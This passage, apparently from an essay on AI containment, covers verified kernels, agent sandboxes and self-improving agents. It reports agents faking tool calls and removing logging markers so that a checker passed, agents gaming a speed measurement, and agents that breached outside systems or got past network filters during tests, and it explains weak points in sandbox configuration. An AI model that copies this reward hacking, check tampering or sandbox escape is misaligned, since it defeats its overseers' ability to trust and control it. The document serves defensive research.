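$$R(\sigma, s) \wedge (s \to s') \;\Rightarrow\; \exists \sigma'\; \big((\sigma \to \sigma') \wedge R(\sigma', s')\big)$$

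If the relation holds at the start, it holds after any number of steps, and every run of the C code matches some run of the abstract specification.

The proof models programs outside the kernel as able to change, at any moment, anything they have access to. The theorem therefore holds for buggy programs, malicious programs and agents that continually rewrite themselves. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, send it into an infinite loop or subvert it with malformed arguments.

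Verification also found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and an early port to another processor had found before verification began in earnest. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification, or places someone had forgotten to update. For example, the interrupt controller on ARM processors returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one line of the kernel compared the result with zero. Many of the bugs found during the project could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole, despite their simple causes. This strongly supports Anderson's low opinion of testing as evidence of safety.

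In 2009 the proof stopped at the C code, so a faulty or malicious compiler could still have produced machine code that did not behave as proved. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the group closed most of this gap. A tool uses a formal model of ARM instructions to translate each function's machine code into logic, and translates the C version into the same form. Automatic solvers then prove that the machine code does only what the C code allows. Anderson had asked for such an independent check of compiler output in 1972.

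The check succeeded for every function in the original proof at a moderate level of compiler optimisation. At the higher level, which the developers normally use, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions. An operator who wanted the full guarantee in 2014 therefore had to accept system calls that were typically 15 to 25 percent slower.

### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel can match its specification and still let one program overwrite another, if the specification allows it. The group therefore proved security properties of the abstract specification, and the refinement proof extends them to the code.

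These theorems take a policy as their input. The operator assigns a label to each program, together with its memory and other objects, and draws arrows between labels to show the rights one has over another. The eight kinds of right include Read, Write, two forms of Send, and Grant, which lets a program pass on capabilities.

*Authority confinement* means that no untrusted program can acquire a right that the policy doesn't give it. The proof of this property covers one system with carefully chosen rules, so it does not contradict the result of Harrison and colleagues. It applies only to policies that meet certain conditions, mainly that no Grant arrow runs between two labels and that no untrusted program has complete control over anything under another label.

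*Integrity* means that a system call changes only what the policy allows the caller to change. Together the two theorems cover any number of calls, because authority confinement ensures that the policy still describes the system when the next call begins.

Suppose an agent's whole environment has the label A, a program that writes the audit log has the label L, and the only arrow is a Send from A to L. The theorems then guarantee that nothing in A can alter the logger's private memory, whatever code the agent writes and whatever system calls it tries. The agent can only send the logger messages. The theorems do not cover the logger's own code, which determines how it handles those messages. If the logger ran commands it found in them, the agent could do anything the logger could do.

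This is very close to the main guarantee people want from a containment kernel, and seL4 has a proof of it for real code.

*Confidentiality* is harder to prove because no single run reveals a leak, as with the e-mail sent at 9:00 or 9:01. The proof therefore compares two states of the system that look identical to program P, and also to the running program if it may send information to P. The states may differ in every other way, such as in the secrets other programs hold. After the kernel takes one step from each state, the two results must still look identical to P.

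seL4 originally failed this test. Its choice of which program to run next could depend on what other programs were doing, and that choice is visible to the program that gets to run. The group replaced the scheduler with one that gives each compartment its turn in a fixed order. The theorem also requires the operator to switch off all interrupts except the timer's, and it doesn't cover leaks through timing, because none of the formal models include time.

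### What the proofs assume

Klein and colleagues were explicit about what they had not proved. As of 2014, the guarantees depended on all of the following:

- The hardware behaves as the formal model describes.
- The handwritten assembly code is correct, including the code that saves and restores a program's registers.
- The kernel handles the processor's caches correctly, including the one that stores address translations.
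- The boot code, about 1,200 lines of C, starts the kernel correctly.
- No device writes to memory directly, since such writes bypass the processor's memory protection.
- The kernel runs on a single processor core.
- The system starts in a state that matches the operator's policy.
- The proof tools are sound. For the main proof, a small independent program can check Isabelle's output. The comparison of C with machine code depends on a larger tool and two automatic solvers.

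The group has since shortened the list. Later proofs cover system initialisation, Intel's 64-bit processors and ARM's support for virtual machines, according to *L4.Verified*, Trustworthy Systems' archive page for the project.

These assumptions are all plausible, but attackers will target them because the proof rules out other ways in. The assumption about direct memory access is probably the most problematic for AI systems, since graphics processors and network cards depend on such access for their speed.

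### What it cost

Klein and colleagues published the following figures in 2014. Some come from week-by-week records and others are estimates.

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design, Haskell prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| Proof that the C code refines the abstract specification | 20.5 |
| Proof for a faster message path, added later | 0.4 |
| Integrity and authority confinement | 0.6 |
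| Confidentiality, with the kernel and specification changes it needed | 3.4 |
| Proof that the machine code matches the C code | 2 |
| Model and proof for setting up systems with given capabilities | 2 |

That totals about 31 person-years. Of the 20.5 for the main proof, 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, and about 11 into proofs specific to seL4. The security theorems took little effort because the group could prove them about the abstract specification. The integrity proof took just over seven person-months, which Klein and colleagues estimate is a tenth of what a direct proof about the C code would have taken.

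The ratios of proof to code are easy to work out. Trustworthy Systems, the research group's website, counts 7,500 lines of C as verified, which is everything except the boot code. The two refinement steps took 110,000 and 55,000 lines of proof:

$$\frac{165{,}000}{7{,}500} = 22 \text{ lines of proof per line of C}$$

$$\frac{11 \text{ person-years}}{7{,}500 \text{ lines}} \approx 1.5 \text{ person-years per thousand lines}$$

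At 1,700 working hours a year, the second figure comes to about two and a half hours per line of C, not counting the tools.

By the standards of secure software this was not expensive. Klein and colleagues put the cost of the kernel and its main proof at \$362 per line, and estimated \$127 per line for a similar kernel now that the tools exist. The industry's rule of thumb for a high security certification, one that doesn't require any proof about the code, was \$1,000 per line. (The 2009 paper gave this as \$10,000, which the later one corrects as a typo.)

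### Why the ratio does not extend to Linux

Linux has on the order of 30 million lines of code, and verifying them at seL4's rate would take about 44,000 person-years. That is already infeasible by hand, and it is probably a large underestimate, because proof effort does not grow in proportion to the amount of code.

Most of the work on seL4 went into invariants, which are statements about the kernel's data that must be true before and after every system call. One invariant requires every reference to point to an object of the expected type. The group proved more than 150 invariants, which took 80 percent of the effort in the larger refinement step. Every operation has to preserve every invariant, including those that concern other parts of the kernel. If doubling a kernel's size doubles both its operations and its invariants, there are four times as many combinations to prove.

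seL4's own history shows how uneven the cost is. A new system call that ran a short sequence of existing ones took a day to write and about a week to verify. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces enlarged the Haskell prototype by 37 percent, changed another 12 percent of it, and cost about 32 percent of the verification time spent until then. Then the group added reply capabilities, which the kernel creates during a message and deletes as soon as the receiver has used them to answer. This affected less than 5 percent of the code, yet verifying it again took a full person-year, or 17 percent of the original proof effort. The existing proofs relied on the kernel creating and deleting capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and now it did so in the middle of ordinary messages.

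In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) studied 15,018 lemmas from the seL4 proofs and two other large Isabelle projects, about 215,000 lines of proof. For each lemma, they compared the size of its statement, including the definitions it depends on, with the size of its proof. Proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size. Their earlier work had found that effort is proportional to proof length, so a specification ten times as large should need about a hundred times the work. For a kernel with ten times seL4's specification, that means 1,100 person-years instead of the 110 that linear growth would give.

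Nobody has tested this relation at close to the size of Linux, and a real project would try to divide the kernel into parts with separate proofs. The study also measures the size of specifications, not code. The two usually grow together, but they don't have to, and a modest specification can take little work to prove. *Automatically Proving Microkernels Free from Privilege Escalation from their Executable* (Nicole, Lemerre and colleagues, 2020) deals with a single property, that no ordinary program can gain the kernel's privileges. The tool it describes analysed the machine code of an unmodified industrial microkernel with 58 lines of human annotation and less than ten minutes of computing. It found a vulnerability in a test version and verified the property for a later one.

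The property is much weaker than seL4's theorems, since it doesn't guarantee that programs are isolated from one another. The tool also can't handle kernels that create new tasks while running, and an agent's tools would need a kernel that does. Nicole and colleagues considered proving even this one property out of reach for kernels the size of Linux.

### How much a small kernel would help

A proof about seL4 would be of little use if most attacks exploited the software that microkernels move into ordinary programs. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) examined this in *The Jury Is In: Monolithic OS Design Is Flawed*, using 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical in a public database of security flaws. For each one, they imagined a system with the same functions on top of a microkernel, with drivers, file systems and network software in separate programs, and judged what an attacker could still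 achieve with the flaw.

They concluded that 96 percent of the flaws would no longer have been critical. The microkernel design alone would have eliminated 29 percent, and a verified microkernel such as seL4 would have raised this to 40 percent. Most of the remaining flaws would have given an attacker control of only one driver or service instead of the whole machine.

The exact percentages deserve some scepticism because they depend on judgments about a system that nobody had built, and Heiser is one of seL4's creators. But the general result is hard to dispute, because a flaw in a Linux driver gives an attacker the kernel's privileges, while the same flaw in a driver that runs as a separate program doesn't. This matters for AI agents today because gVisor and Firecracker, two sandboxes that run agents' code, both run on Linux.

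The one prominent practical trial was part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Engineers rebuilt the software of an unmanned Boeing helicopter on seL4 and put less trusted functions, such as the camera, in a virtual machine running Linux. Professional attackers received full control of that virtual machine and tried to reach the rest of the helicopter's systems, but failed. They could crash the virtual machine, but the helicopter kept flying normally. A failed attack proves little by itself, as Anderson pointed out, but this result matched the integrity theorem's prediction. The trial was also a suitable test of containment because the attackers started inside the virtual machine.

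### xv6, proved with AI agents

People wrote seL4's main proofs by hand. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to help write the proofs for the xv6 kernel. xv6 is a small Unix-like system from MIT, where students learn by extending it. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Unlike seL4, it includes a file system and a disk driver, runs on several processor cores at once, and was not written with verification in mind.

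The theorem is about the bytes the build produces, both the kernel's machine code and the initial contents of the disk, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. The proof also covers the boot code, assembly code, address translation, direct memory access by the disk, and power failures. Several of these were assumptions in the seL4 proof.

The top-level theorem describes what can appear on the console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors, however the processor cores interleave their work. The theorem would be false if the kernel corrupted memory, mixed up two processes or loaded the wrong program from disk.

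The more interesting case for containment is the `seccomp` command, which runs an arbitrary unverified program in a sandbox. According to the theorem, the program cannot corrupt the kernel, and cannot modify any file except through files already open when it started. It can still print anything on the console until the next restart.

The work took 102 days, including developing the proof framework, and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof. It uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. If both authors worked full-time on all 102 days, they spent just under one person-year.

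| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of source code in the proof | 7,500 | 6,657 |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 22 | about 240 |
| Person-years, including tools | 20.5 | at most about 1 |

The proof is about ten times as long per line of code, but people spent roughly a twentieth of the time on it. The comparison is rough because the theorems differ, Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on mature tools that didn't exist in 2005, and the table leaves out the cost of running the agents. Still, the difference is too large for these points to explain fully.

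The remaining human work was mostly design. Kaashoek and Zeldovich devised the method, planned the proof in detail, and worked closely on the intermediate layers and specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They did not need to read the 1.6 million lines of proof or trust the agents, because the proof checker Rocq verifies every step.

The theorem still requires trust in a formal model of RISC-V processors from the organisation that maintains the standard, and in the authors' own models of memory, the disk controller and other devices. That trust can be misplaced, as the authors found and fixed a bug in the official processor model. Their memory model also assumes that processors write to memory in a more orderly way than the RISC-V standard requires. People still have to judge whether the theorem states the property they want.

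The proof also leaves out two properties that matter for containment. It doesn't show that one process cannot read another's secrets. seL4's confidentiality theorem does show this, except for leaks through timing and a few similar channels. The proof also doesn't show that the system will ever respond. A machine that printed nothing would satisfy the theorem, so xv6 was also run to confirm that it produces output.

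### Whether cheap proofs make size unimportant

Until recently, the strongest practical argument for a small kernel was that nobody could afford to prove a large one correct. Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, still calls such verification economically infeasible for the vast majority of software modules. The xv6 result makes that look doubtful for small modules, because it shows that proving a small kernel has become cheap. It is much weaker evidence about large ones, since xv6 has slightly less code than seL4 and nobody has yet done the same for a kernel of a million lines. But agents can keep checking thousands of combinations of operations and invariants, so the limit will probably rise.

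A second reason to keep a kernel small would remain even if proofs took less work. A proof checker can compare a program with its specification, but only people can judge whether the specification describes what they want. Klein and colleagues wrote that a cynic might say their proof only shows that the code is as buggy as the specification, and they agreed that this was partly true. seL4's abstract specification is about a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, which is still long enough for a person to misread.

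The seL4 team proved shorter theorems about the specification, such as integrity. A person who trusts the checker can read the short theorem and skip everything beneath it. This approach also seems to work for large kernels. If proofs took almost no effort, someone could prove an integrity theorem about a million lines of code, and people would only have to read the theorem.

The theorem would be longer for a larger kernel, because stating integrity requires defining which changes each kind of right permits. seL4 needs only eight rights because it has few kinds of object. A kernel that also contains file systems, network protocols and graphics needs a definition of permitted changes for all of them, and any mistake in these definitions can leave a security hole that the proof does not detect. Each driver inside the kernel also needs a trusted model of its device. xv6 needed only a handful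 of these models, but Linux supports thousands of devices, many with incomplete documentation.

xv6's own theorem has this problem on a small scale. It is readable partly because it covers only a few commands. If a user runs `echo xx > /sh`, which overwrites the command shell, the theorem guarantees that the kernel's internal data stays consistent but not what the console will show afterwards. A theorem that covered every command would be much longer.

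Proofs that take less work weaken the case for keeping a containment kernel's code short, but there is just as much reason to keep its specification small. The kernel could reasonably grow to include faster algorithms or support for more processor cores, since these barely change the specification. Each new kind of effect that the kernel has to allow or refuse does add to the specification, because people must decide what the correct behaviour is, and no proof can check that decision.

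## Sandboxes used to run code written by AI agents

The sandboxes that run agents' code in 2026 generally do not use a formally verified kernel. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) lists 22 of them, including his own. Some rely on restrictions in the host computer's kernel, some on a language runtime, and some on a virtual machine with a separate kernel.

To see how these differ, suppose that `chart`, the tool from the signing example, opens its input file, `sales.csv`. On an ordinary Linux machine, `chart` puts the number of the `open` system call and the memory address of the file's name into the processor's registers, then executes a special instruction that switches the processor to privileged mode. The kernel finds the file, checks that this user may read it, and returns a file descriptor, a number that `chart` uses for later reads.

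### A Linux container

A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine. Namespaces give the group its own set of files, processes and network interfaces. Control groups limit its memory and processor time, and a filter called seccomp blocks selected system calls.

The `open` call from `chart` goes directly to the host's kernel. The kernel first runs the filter, which can check the call's number and numeric arguments but not the file's name, because it receives only the name's address. Docker's default filter allows `open`. The kernel then looks for `sales.csv` among the container's files and opens it with the same code it uses for every other program on the machine.

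Containers share the host's Linux kernel, so the whole kernel has to be trusted. A flaw in any system call they are allowed to make can give an attacker control of the host and every other container on it. Operators can block more calls, but then some programs stop working. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 different system calls, whereas a trivial program needs 15.

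Containers are popular because they add so little overhead. In *The True Cost of Containing*, Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019) timed a very simple system call at 0.29 microseconds in a container and 0.22 outside one.

### gVisor's second kernel

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the program and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary process, written in the memory-safe language Go, that implements Linux's system calls itself. Linux's system-call filters alone would still let the program call the kernel that enforces them, so gVisor uses them only as a further layer of defence.

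When `chart` calls `open`, gVisor intercepts the call and the Sentry handles it. If `sales.csv` is in a file system that the Sentry keeps in its own memory, the host isn't involved. If the file is on the host, the Sentry sends a request to a separate process, the Gofer, which opens the file and returns a descriptor. In the standard design, the Sentry cannot open host files or create network sockets itself, because gVisor's engineers identified those two calls as common routes of attack. When `chart` reads the file, the Sentry makes its own read call to the host and never forwards the program's call.

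An attacker who exploits a flaw in gVisor's Sentry gains control of a process that can make only about 55 kinds of host system call, so the attacker usually needs a second flaw to reach the host. However, the Sentry is a sizeable program that implements more than 200 Linux calls, several file systems and a network stack. Operators can also weaken the boundary. gVisor's *Security Model* describes one option that lets the Sentry open host files and another that lets it create host sockets.

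The main drawback is speed. Young and colleagues found that opening and closing a file on the host took 216 times as long in gVisor as in a container (518 microseconds versus 2.4). Simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long, and importing Python modules from the host usually took two to four times as long. gVisor is probably faster now, because it introduced a faster way to intercept system calls in 2023 (*Releasing Systrap*).

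These delays hardly matter for many agents. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare AI agents running inside gVisor, reports 20 to 40 percent overhead on sequential file reads and an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds per network connection. By comparison, the language model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. But a coding agent that builds a large program may open 10,000 files per build, which would add about five seconds at the 2019 speed. *Sandlock* (2026) also warns of compatibility problems with build tools that depend on subtle details of system calls.

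### A Firecracker microVM

Amazon Web Services developed Firecracker to run customers' code in its Lambda service. Firecracker runs each customer function in its own microVM, a virtual machine with very few virtual devices. E2B, a company that offers cloud sandboxes for agents, also uses Firecracker, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026).

In Firecracker, `chart` makes its `open` call to a guest kernel, a separate copy of Linux inside the virtual machine. The guest kernel finds `sales.csv` in its own file system. If it needs data from the disk, it requests numbered blocks from a virtual disk. The request leaves the virtual machine through KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, and reaches the Firecracker process, which reads the matching bytes from a file on the host. The host handles only block numbers, never the name `sales.csv`. Agache and colleagues chose this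 design because sharing a folder directly would have exposed the host's large and complex file-system code.

Firecracker's isolation does not depend on the guest kernel, so a flaw in that kernel gives an attacker no access outside the virtual machine. The trusted parts are Firecracker itself (about 50,000 lines of Rust), KVM (about 120,000 lines) and the rest of the host's Linux system. QEMU, the established alternative to Firecracker, has more than 1.4 million lines.

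An attacker who exploits a flaw in Firecracker gains control of a process with few privileges and access to only a handful of files. Linux's filter limits that process to 24 system calls, according to Agache and colleagues. A flaw in KVM is worse because KVM runs with the host kernel's privileges, so an attacker could take over every virtual machine on the computer. Virtual machines that share a processor can also leak information through its hardware, so Agache and colleagues recommend several protective settings for public clouds.

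A Firecracker microVM starts in about an eighth of a second and adds about 3 megabytes of memory, compared with 131 for QEMU. In the 2020 tests, a Firecracker guest managed about 13,000 small reads per second from a disk that could serve over 340,000. Nearly all Linux software runs unchanged. The main exception is software that needs special hardware. For instance, Firecracker's developers removed support for graphics processors, so an agent can't train models on one inside a Firecracker microVM.

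Even an eighth of a second is long for an agent that runs many tiny scripts. *Sandlock* gives the example of a Python program that runs for 50 milliseconds. Operators can reuse one virtual machine for many scripts, as Lambda does with repeated calls to the same function, but then anything one script leaves behind can affect the next.

### A WebAssembly runtime

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that a runtime translates into machine code. It has no instruction for system calls, so a WebAssembly program, called a module, can act on the outside world only by calling functions that the runtime supplies. The module can use only its own block of memory, because the runtime checks every access against the block's limits.

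To open `sales.csv`, `chart` calls one of the supplied functions with a folder handle and a name within that folder. The runtime checks that the name doesn't lead outside the folder, then itself makes the `open` call to the host's kernel. The handle is a capability, so a module with no folder handles cannot open any files. If the operator leaves out the function, a module that needs it won't start.

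The trusted parts are the translator, the supplied functions and the host's kernel. Runtimes range from small interpreters to large optimising compilers, so the amount of trusted code varies widely. If the translator gets one memory check wrong, a module may be able to read or change the runtime's own memory and then act with all the rights of the runtime's process. Careful operators therefore put the runtime inside a second sandbox.

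Starting a WebAssembly module usually takes far less time than booting a virtual machine. But each program must first be compiled to WebAssembly, and many programs depend on Linux features that the runtime doesn't supply. Agache and colleagues rejected language-based isolation for AWS Lambda because customers need to run arbitrary Linux programs. A coding agent has much the same need, since it installs other people's packages and runs their build tools.

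### How much of Linux remains in use

Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020), in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, measured how much host kernel code the first three arrangements use. They ran the same four workloads (processor, memory, network and file writing) under each arrangement and recorded which of the kernel's 806,318 lines ran at least once.

| | Host system calls allowed, out of about 350 | Lines of host kernel code that ran |
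|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | All | 63,163 |
| Linux container | All but 44 | 90,595 |
| gVisor | 53, or 68 with host networking | 91,161 |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 |

Surprisingly, every sandbox in the study made the host's kernel run more code than it ran with no sandbox. The sandboxes can still be useful, because the study counted the code that harmless programs happened to use, not the code that a hostile program could reach. In gVisor and Firecracker, a hostile program cannot call the host's kernel directly. But the figures show that both designs leave Linux in the trusted computing base. Even without the rest of Linux, Firecracker and KVM together have more than twenty times as much code as the verified part of seL4.

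### SideKernel, a sandbox for coding agents

Prasakis built SideKernel for people who run Claude Code on a Mac. It starts a microVM with a reduced Linux kernel on top of Apple's virtualisation software. SideKernel pins the hashes of the kernel and the guest's initial files, applying the hash check from the signing example to the sandbox's own parts. The design assumes that the agent is hostile and has full control inside the virtual machine, whether malicious text misled it or the model made a mistake.

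The mechanism is a strong one, but several features deliberately open holes in it for convenience:

- The folder in which the user starts SideKernel is available inside the virtual machine, and changes go both ways. Prasakis accepts the risk that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything in it.
- When a program inside opens a network port, SideKernel makes the port available on the Mac automatically. Prasakis notes that a malicious agent could use this to offer harmful services to the host.
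- A network switch blocks all outside traffic except to Anthropic's servers, which the agent needs to reach its model. While the switch is off, the agent has ordinary internet access. Turning blocking off requires the user's approval.
- A `save` command inside the virtual machine keeps installed packages and settings for future sessions. An agent with full control inside could presumably run it too, and so pass changes to later sandboxes.

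SideKernel handles credentials more strictly. A small proxy on the Mac adds the user's Claude credentials to requests after they leave the virtual machine, so the agent normally never has them. (They are briefly inside if the user first logs in there.)

Prasakis made these compromises because many people don't use a sandbox. In his survey, only 26 of 68 users of coding agents were running one, and 21 of the 35 who had never used one said they had never considered it. The sample was small and a third of it worked in security, so Prasakis expects the true rate of use to be lower. SideKernel and the commercial product Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 of his 23 tests, but the tests measured convenient features, not resistance to attack. SideKernel has not had a formal security review.

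### Why a sound mechanism is not enough

A sandbox has a mechanism and a configuration, which sets the policy the mechanism enforces. Even if SideKernel ran on a kernel fully proved correct, the agent could still delete the user's project, because the user shared the project folder with write access. seL4's integrity theorem has the same limit, since it takes the policy as given.

Shared files carry the risk already noted for interpreters, because people later run the agent's code outside the sandbox. *Sandlock* addresses part of this risk by capturing an agent's file changes so that someone can preview them before keeping or discarding them. How well this works depends on how well that person reviews the changes.

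Network rules usually specify which destinations code can reach. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, for example, filters traffic by domain, which blocks unlisted sites but doesn't by itself distinguish reading a page from publishing one on the same site. *Sandlock* can also filter by the type of web request and the path within a site. gVisor leaves network policy to other tools, and its *Security Model* warns that an attacker doesn't need to escape the sandbox if a vulnerable service is reachable over the network.

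Credentials let an agent act on other people's computers. If an agent holds a key that can delete a company's database, it can delete the database without escaping the sandbox. A proxy like SideKernel's stops the agent from copying the key, but the agent can still send any request the proxy allows. The operator therefore also has to limit what the key permits.

Rivet's *Security Model* documents a sandbox that runs WebAssembly, JavaScript and Python. It lists the application that sets up the sandbox as trusted, because that application chooses the permissions, shared folders and credentials. Most sandboxes depend on a similar component, and operators should count it in the trusted computing base.

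### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in tests or training had reached real systems outside their intended environment. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Prasakis attributes the failure to the sandbox's controls on outgoing traffic. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, an OpenAI agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot despite a network filter, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

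All three accounts attribute the problem to the environment's configuration or network controls, and none to the boundary between a virtual machine and its host. That fits the argument that configuration needs as much scrutiny as the mechanism, though three brief public accounts are thin evidence. The Hugging Face case also involved software vulnerabilities, so stricter settings alone might not have prevented it.

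The developers responded by changing their controls and training schedules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face incident as one reason for strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was tightening sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI restarted that run later in August, then paused training of its most capable models after the September incident. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

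In September 2026, OpenAI also said that safety cases covering containment should be required before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

A case that a sandbox can contain a model would have to cover the sandbox's configuration as well as its isolation mechanism. Evidence about a virtual machine monitor can apply to every environment that uses the same version in the same way, but evidence about network rules, shared files and credentials applies only to environments with those settings. A large training run may use many different settings. The model also becomes more capable during training, so an early version's failure to escape is weak evidence that a later version would fail too.

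## Self-improving agents that cannot edit their grader

A sandbox limits what an agent's code can reach, but an agent that rewrites itself also needs a way to decide which versions to keep. Usually a separate program, the grader, runs each new version on a set of tasks and scores it. An agent that could edit the grader could raise its score without improving, so designers keep the grader outside the part the agent can edit. Four systems from 2025 and 2026 draw this boundary in different places.

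### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in the 2000s, is a theoretical program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for a real AI agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

Their system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with a tool for running shell commands and another for editing files. It then repeats a cycle:

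1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. A fixed procedure uses the parent's benchmark logs to choose one feature to add.
3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system scores the new agent on coding tasks. The archive keeps every version that works and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because later improvements may build on it.

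The agent could edit its own Python code, including its prompts, tools and workflow. The language model, the benchmarks, the archive and the rule for picking parents stayed fixed.

After 80 cycles, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The gains didn't depend on the model used during the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the final agent solved 59.5 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 percent for the original agent.

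A side experiment is more relevant to containment. The model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without running anything, including, in one log, a report that tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues gave the system the goal of fixing this fault. To measure the fault, the harness added markers to the log whenever a tool ran, and a checking function searched the model's own text for these markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a tool call. The agent could not see the checking function while it modified itself.

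One version got a perfect score after two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The checker then found no imitations, but the underlying fault remained.

The check failed because it relied on a log produced by the agent's own code, which the agent could edit, even though the agent hadn't edited the checker itself. By Anderson's standard, the logging code was part of the mechanism, so it had to be tamperproof too. Hiding the checker helped somewhat, since gaming happened more often when the agent could see it.

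Zhang and colleagues suggested exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it. That is close to a containment kernel, but their experiments relied on sandboxes, time limits and people reviewing the changes.

### Hyperagents and an editable improvement procedure

One of several successors, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its tools while working on a task, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Most of the successors kept a handwritten procedure for deciding what to improve, but *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too. Its system combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both agents, in a single program.

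The researchers let the system evolve on two jobs, predicting which papers a conference had accepted and designing reward functions for a simulated robot. They then froze the resulting meta agents and had them produce agents for a new job, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 attempts, the best agents reached a median accuracy of 63 percent. The best agents produced by the original meta agent had a median of zero, partly because they never learned to answer in the required format.

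In the main experiments, the system still couldn't change how it picked parents or evaluated agents. Zhang and colleagues say this restriction makes the experiments more stable and safer, but they also count it as a limitation and propose making both processes editable in future work.

If an agent changes how it searches for improvements, people can still compare its versions on the same tests. But if it changes the tests, a higher score may only mean that the tests got easier.

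The agents also could not see the final test tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that this prevents leaks of the test data but doesn't stop agents from gaming the training score used to select which agents reproduce.

### AIDE² and the hidden grade

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI used hidden data in the selection step itself. Their system AIDE², which Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe, has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for a set of tasks and sees a public score for each attempt. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent. The system keeps a rewrite only if it raises a private grade:

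$$G = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, and $p_i$ is the score that the research agent's solution to task $i$ gets on data the agent never sees. Each version gets the same dollar budget, so none can outscore the others by spending more.

The research agent never sees its grade, but the outer-loop agent does, because it needs the grade to decide what to try next. It could therefore learn to exploit quirks of the grade, or benefit from luck, since the best of 100 noisy grades is probably too high. Srikanth and colleagues checked for both problems with four outside benchmarks that played no part in the selection.

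In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A production agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on every outside benchmark, so the improvement was probably real.

Gaming also became less common. In a separate test, agents wrote small programs for graphics processors and saw how fast each ran in isolation. The researchers then used the programs in real training runs to see how much of the speedup remained. The original agent gamed the isolated measurement in 55 percent of cases, the final agent in 32 percent and the production agent in 39 percent. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused the drop, and the final agent's rate is still high.

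One accepted change shows how hard it is to separate an agent from its grader. The hidden scoring script for one task crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues note with interest that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the patch was a change to the agent that altered how a hidden scoring script behaved, and a less helpful patch might have raised the grade unfairly in the same way.

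The final agent also includes a rule against choosing solutions that scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed earlier runs, the rule never changed a choice. A grade based only on results lets useless code like this accumulate, which makes the agent harder for people to audit.

### The Infinity Machine's kernel and genome

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) is the clearest attempt so far to write the boundary down. Ganesan, an independent researcher, built an agent for research problems whose answers can be checked with a program or real data, such as finding a smaller circuit for a given job. The system consists of an "immutable kernel" and an editable "genome".

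The kernel contains:

- the scorers and the hidden test data;
- the gate, which accepts or rejects edits to the genome;
- the archive of earlier genomes, from which the operator can restore any version;
- the spending limits and the log of rewards;
- the program that keeps long jobs running;
- the rules that choose a search strategy and a model for each run.

The genome contains:

- the prompts of the task agent and the meta agent;
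- the meta agent's procedure, including a script that looks for weaknesses in past runs;
- the tools and skills, with tests for each;
- a "playbook" of lessons, each with its evidence and a confidence level.

The genome should contain anything an agent might have a legitimate reason to change, except anything that would let it change its own grade.

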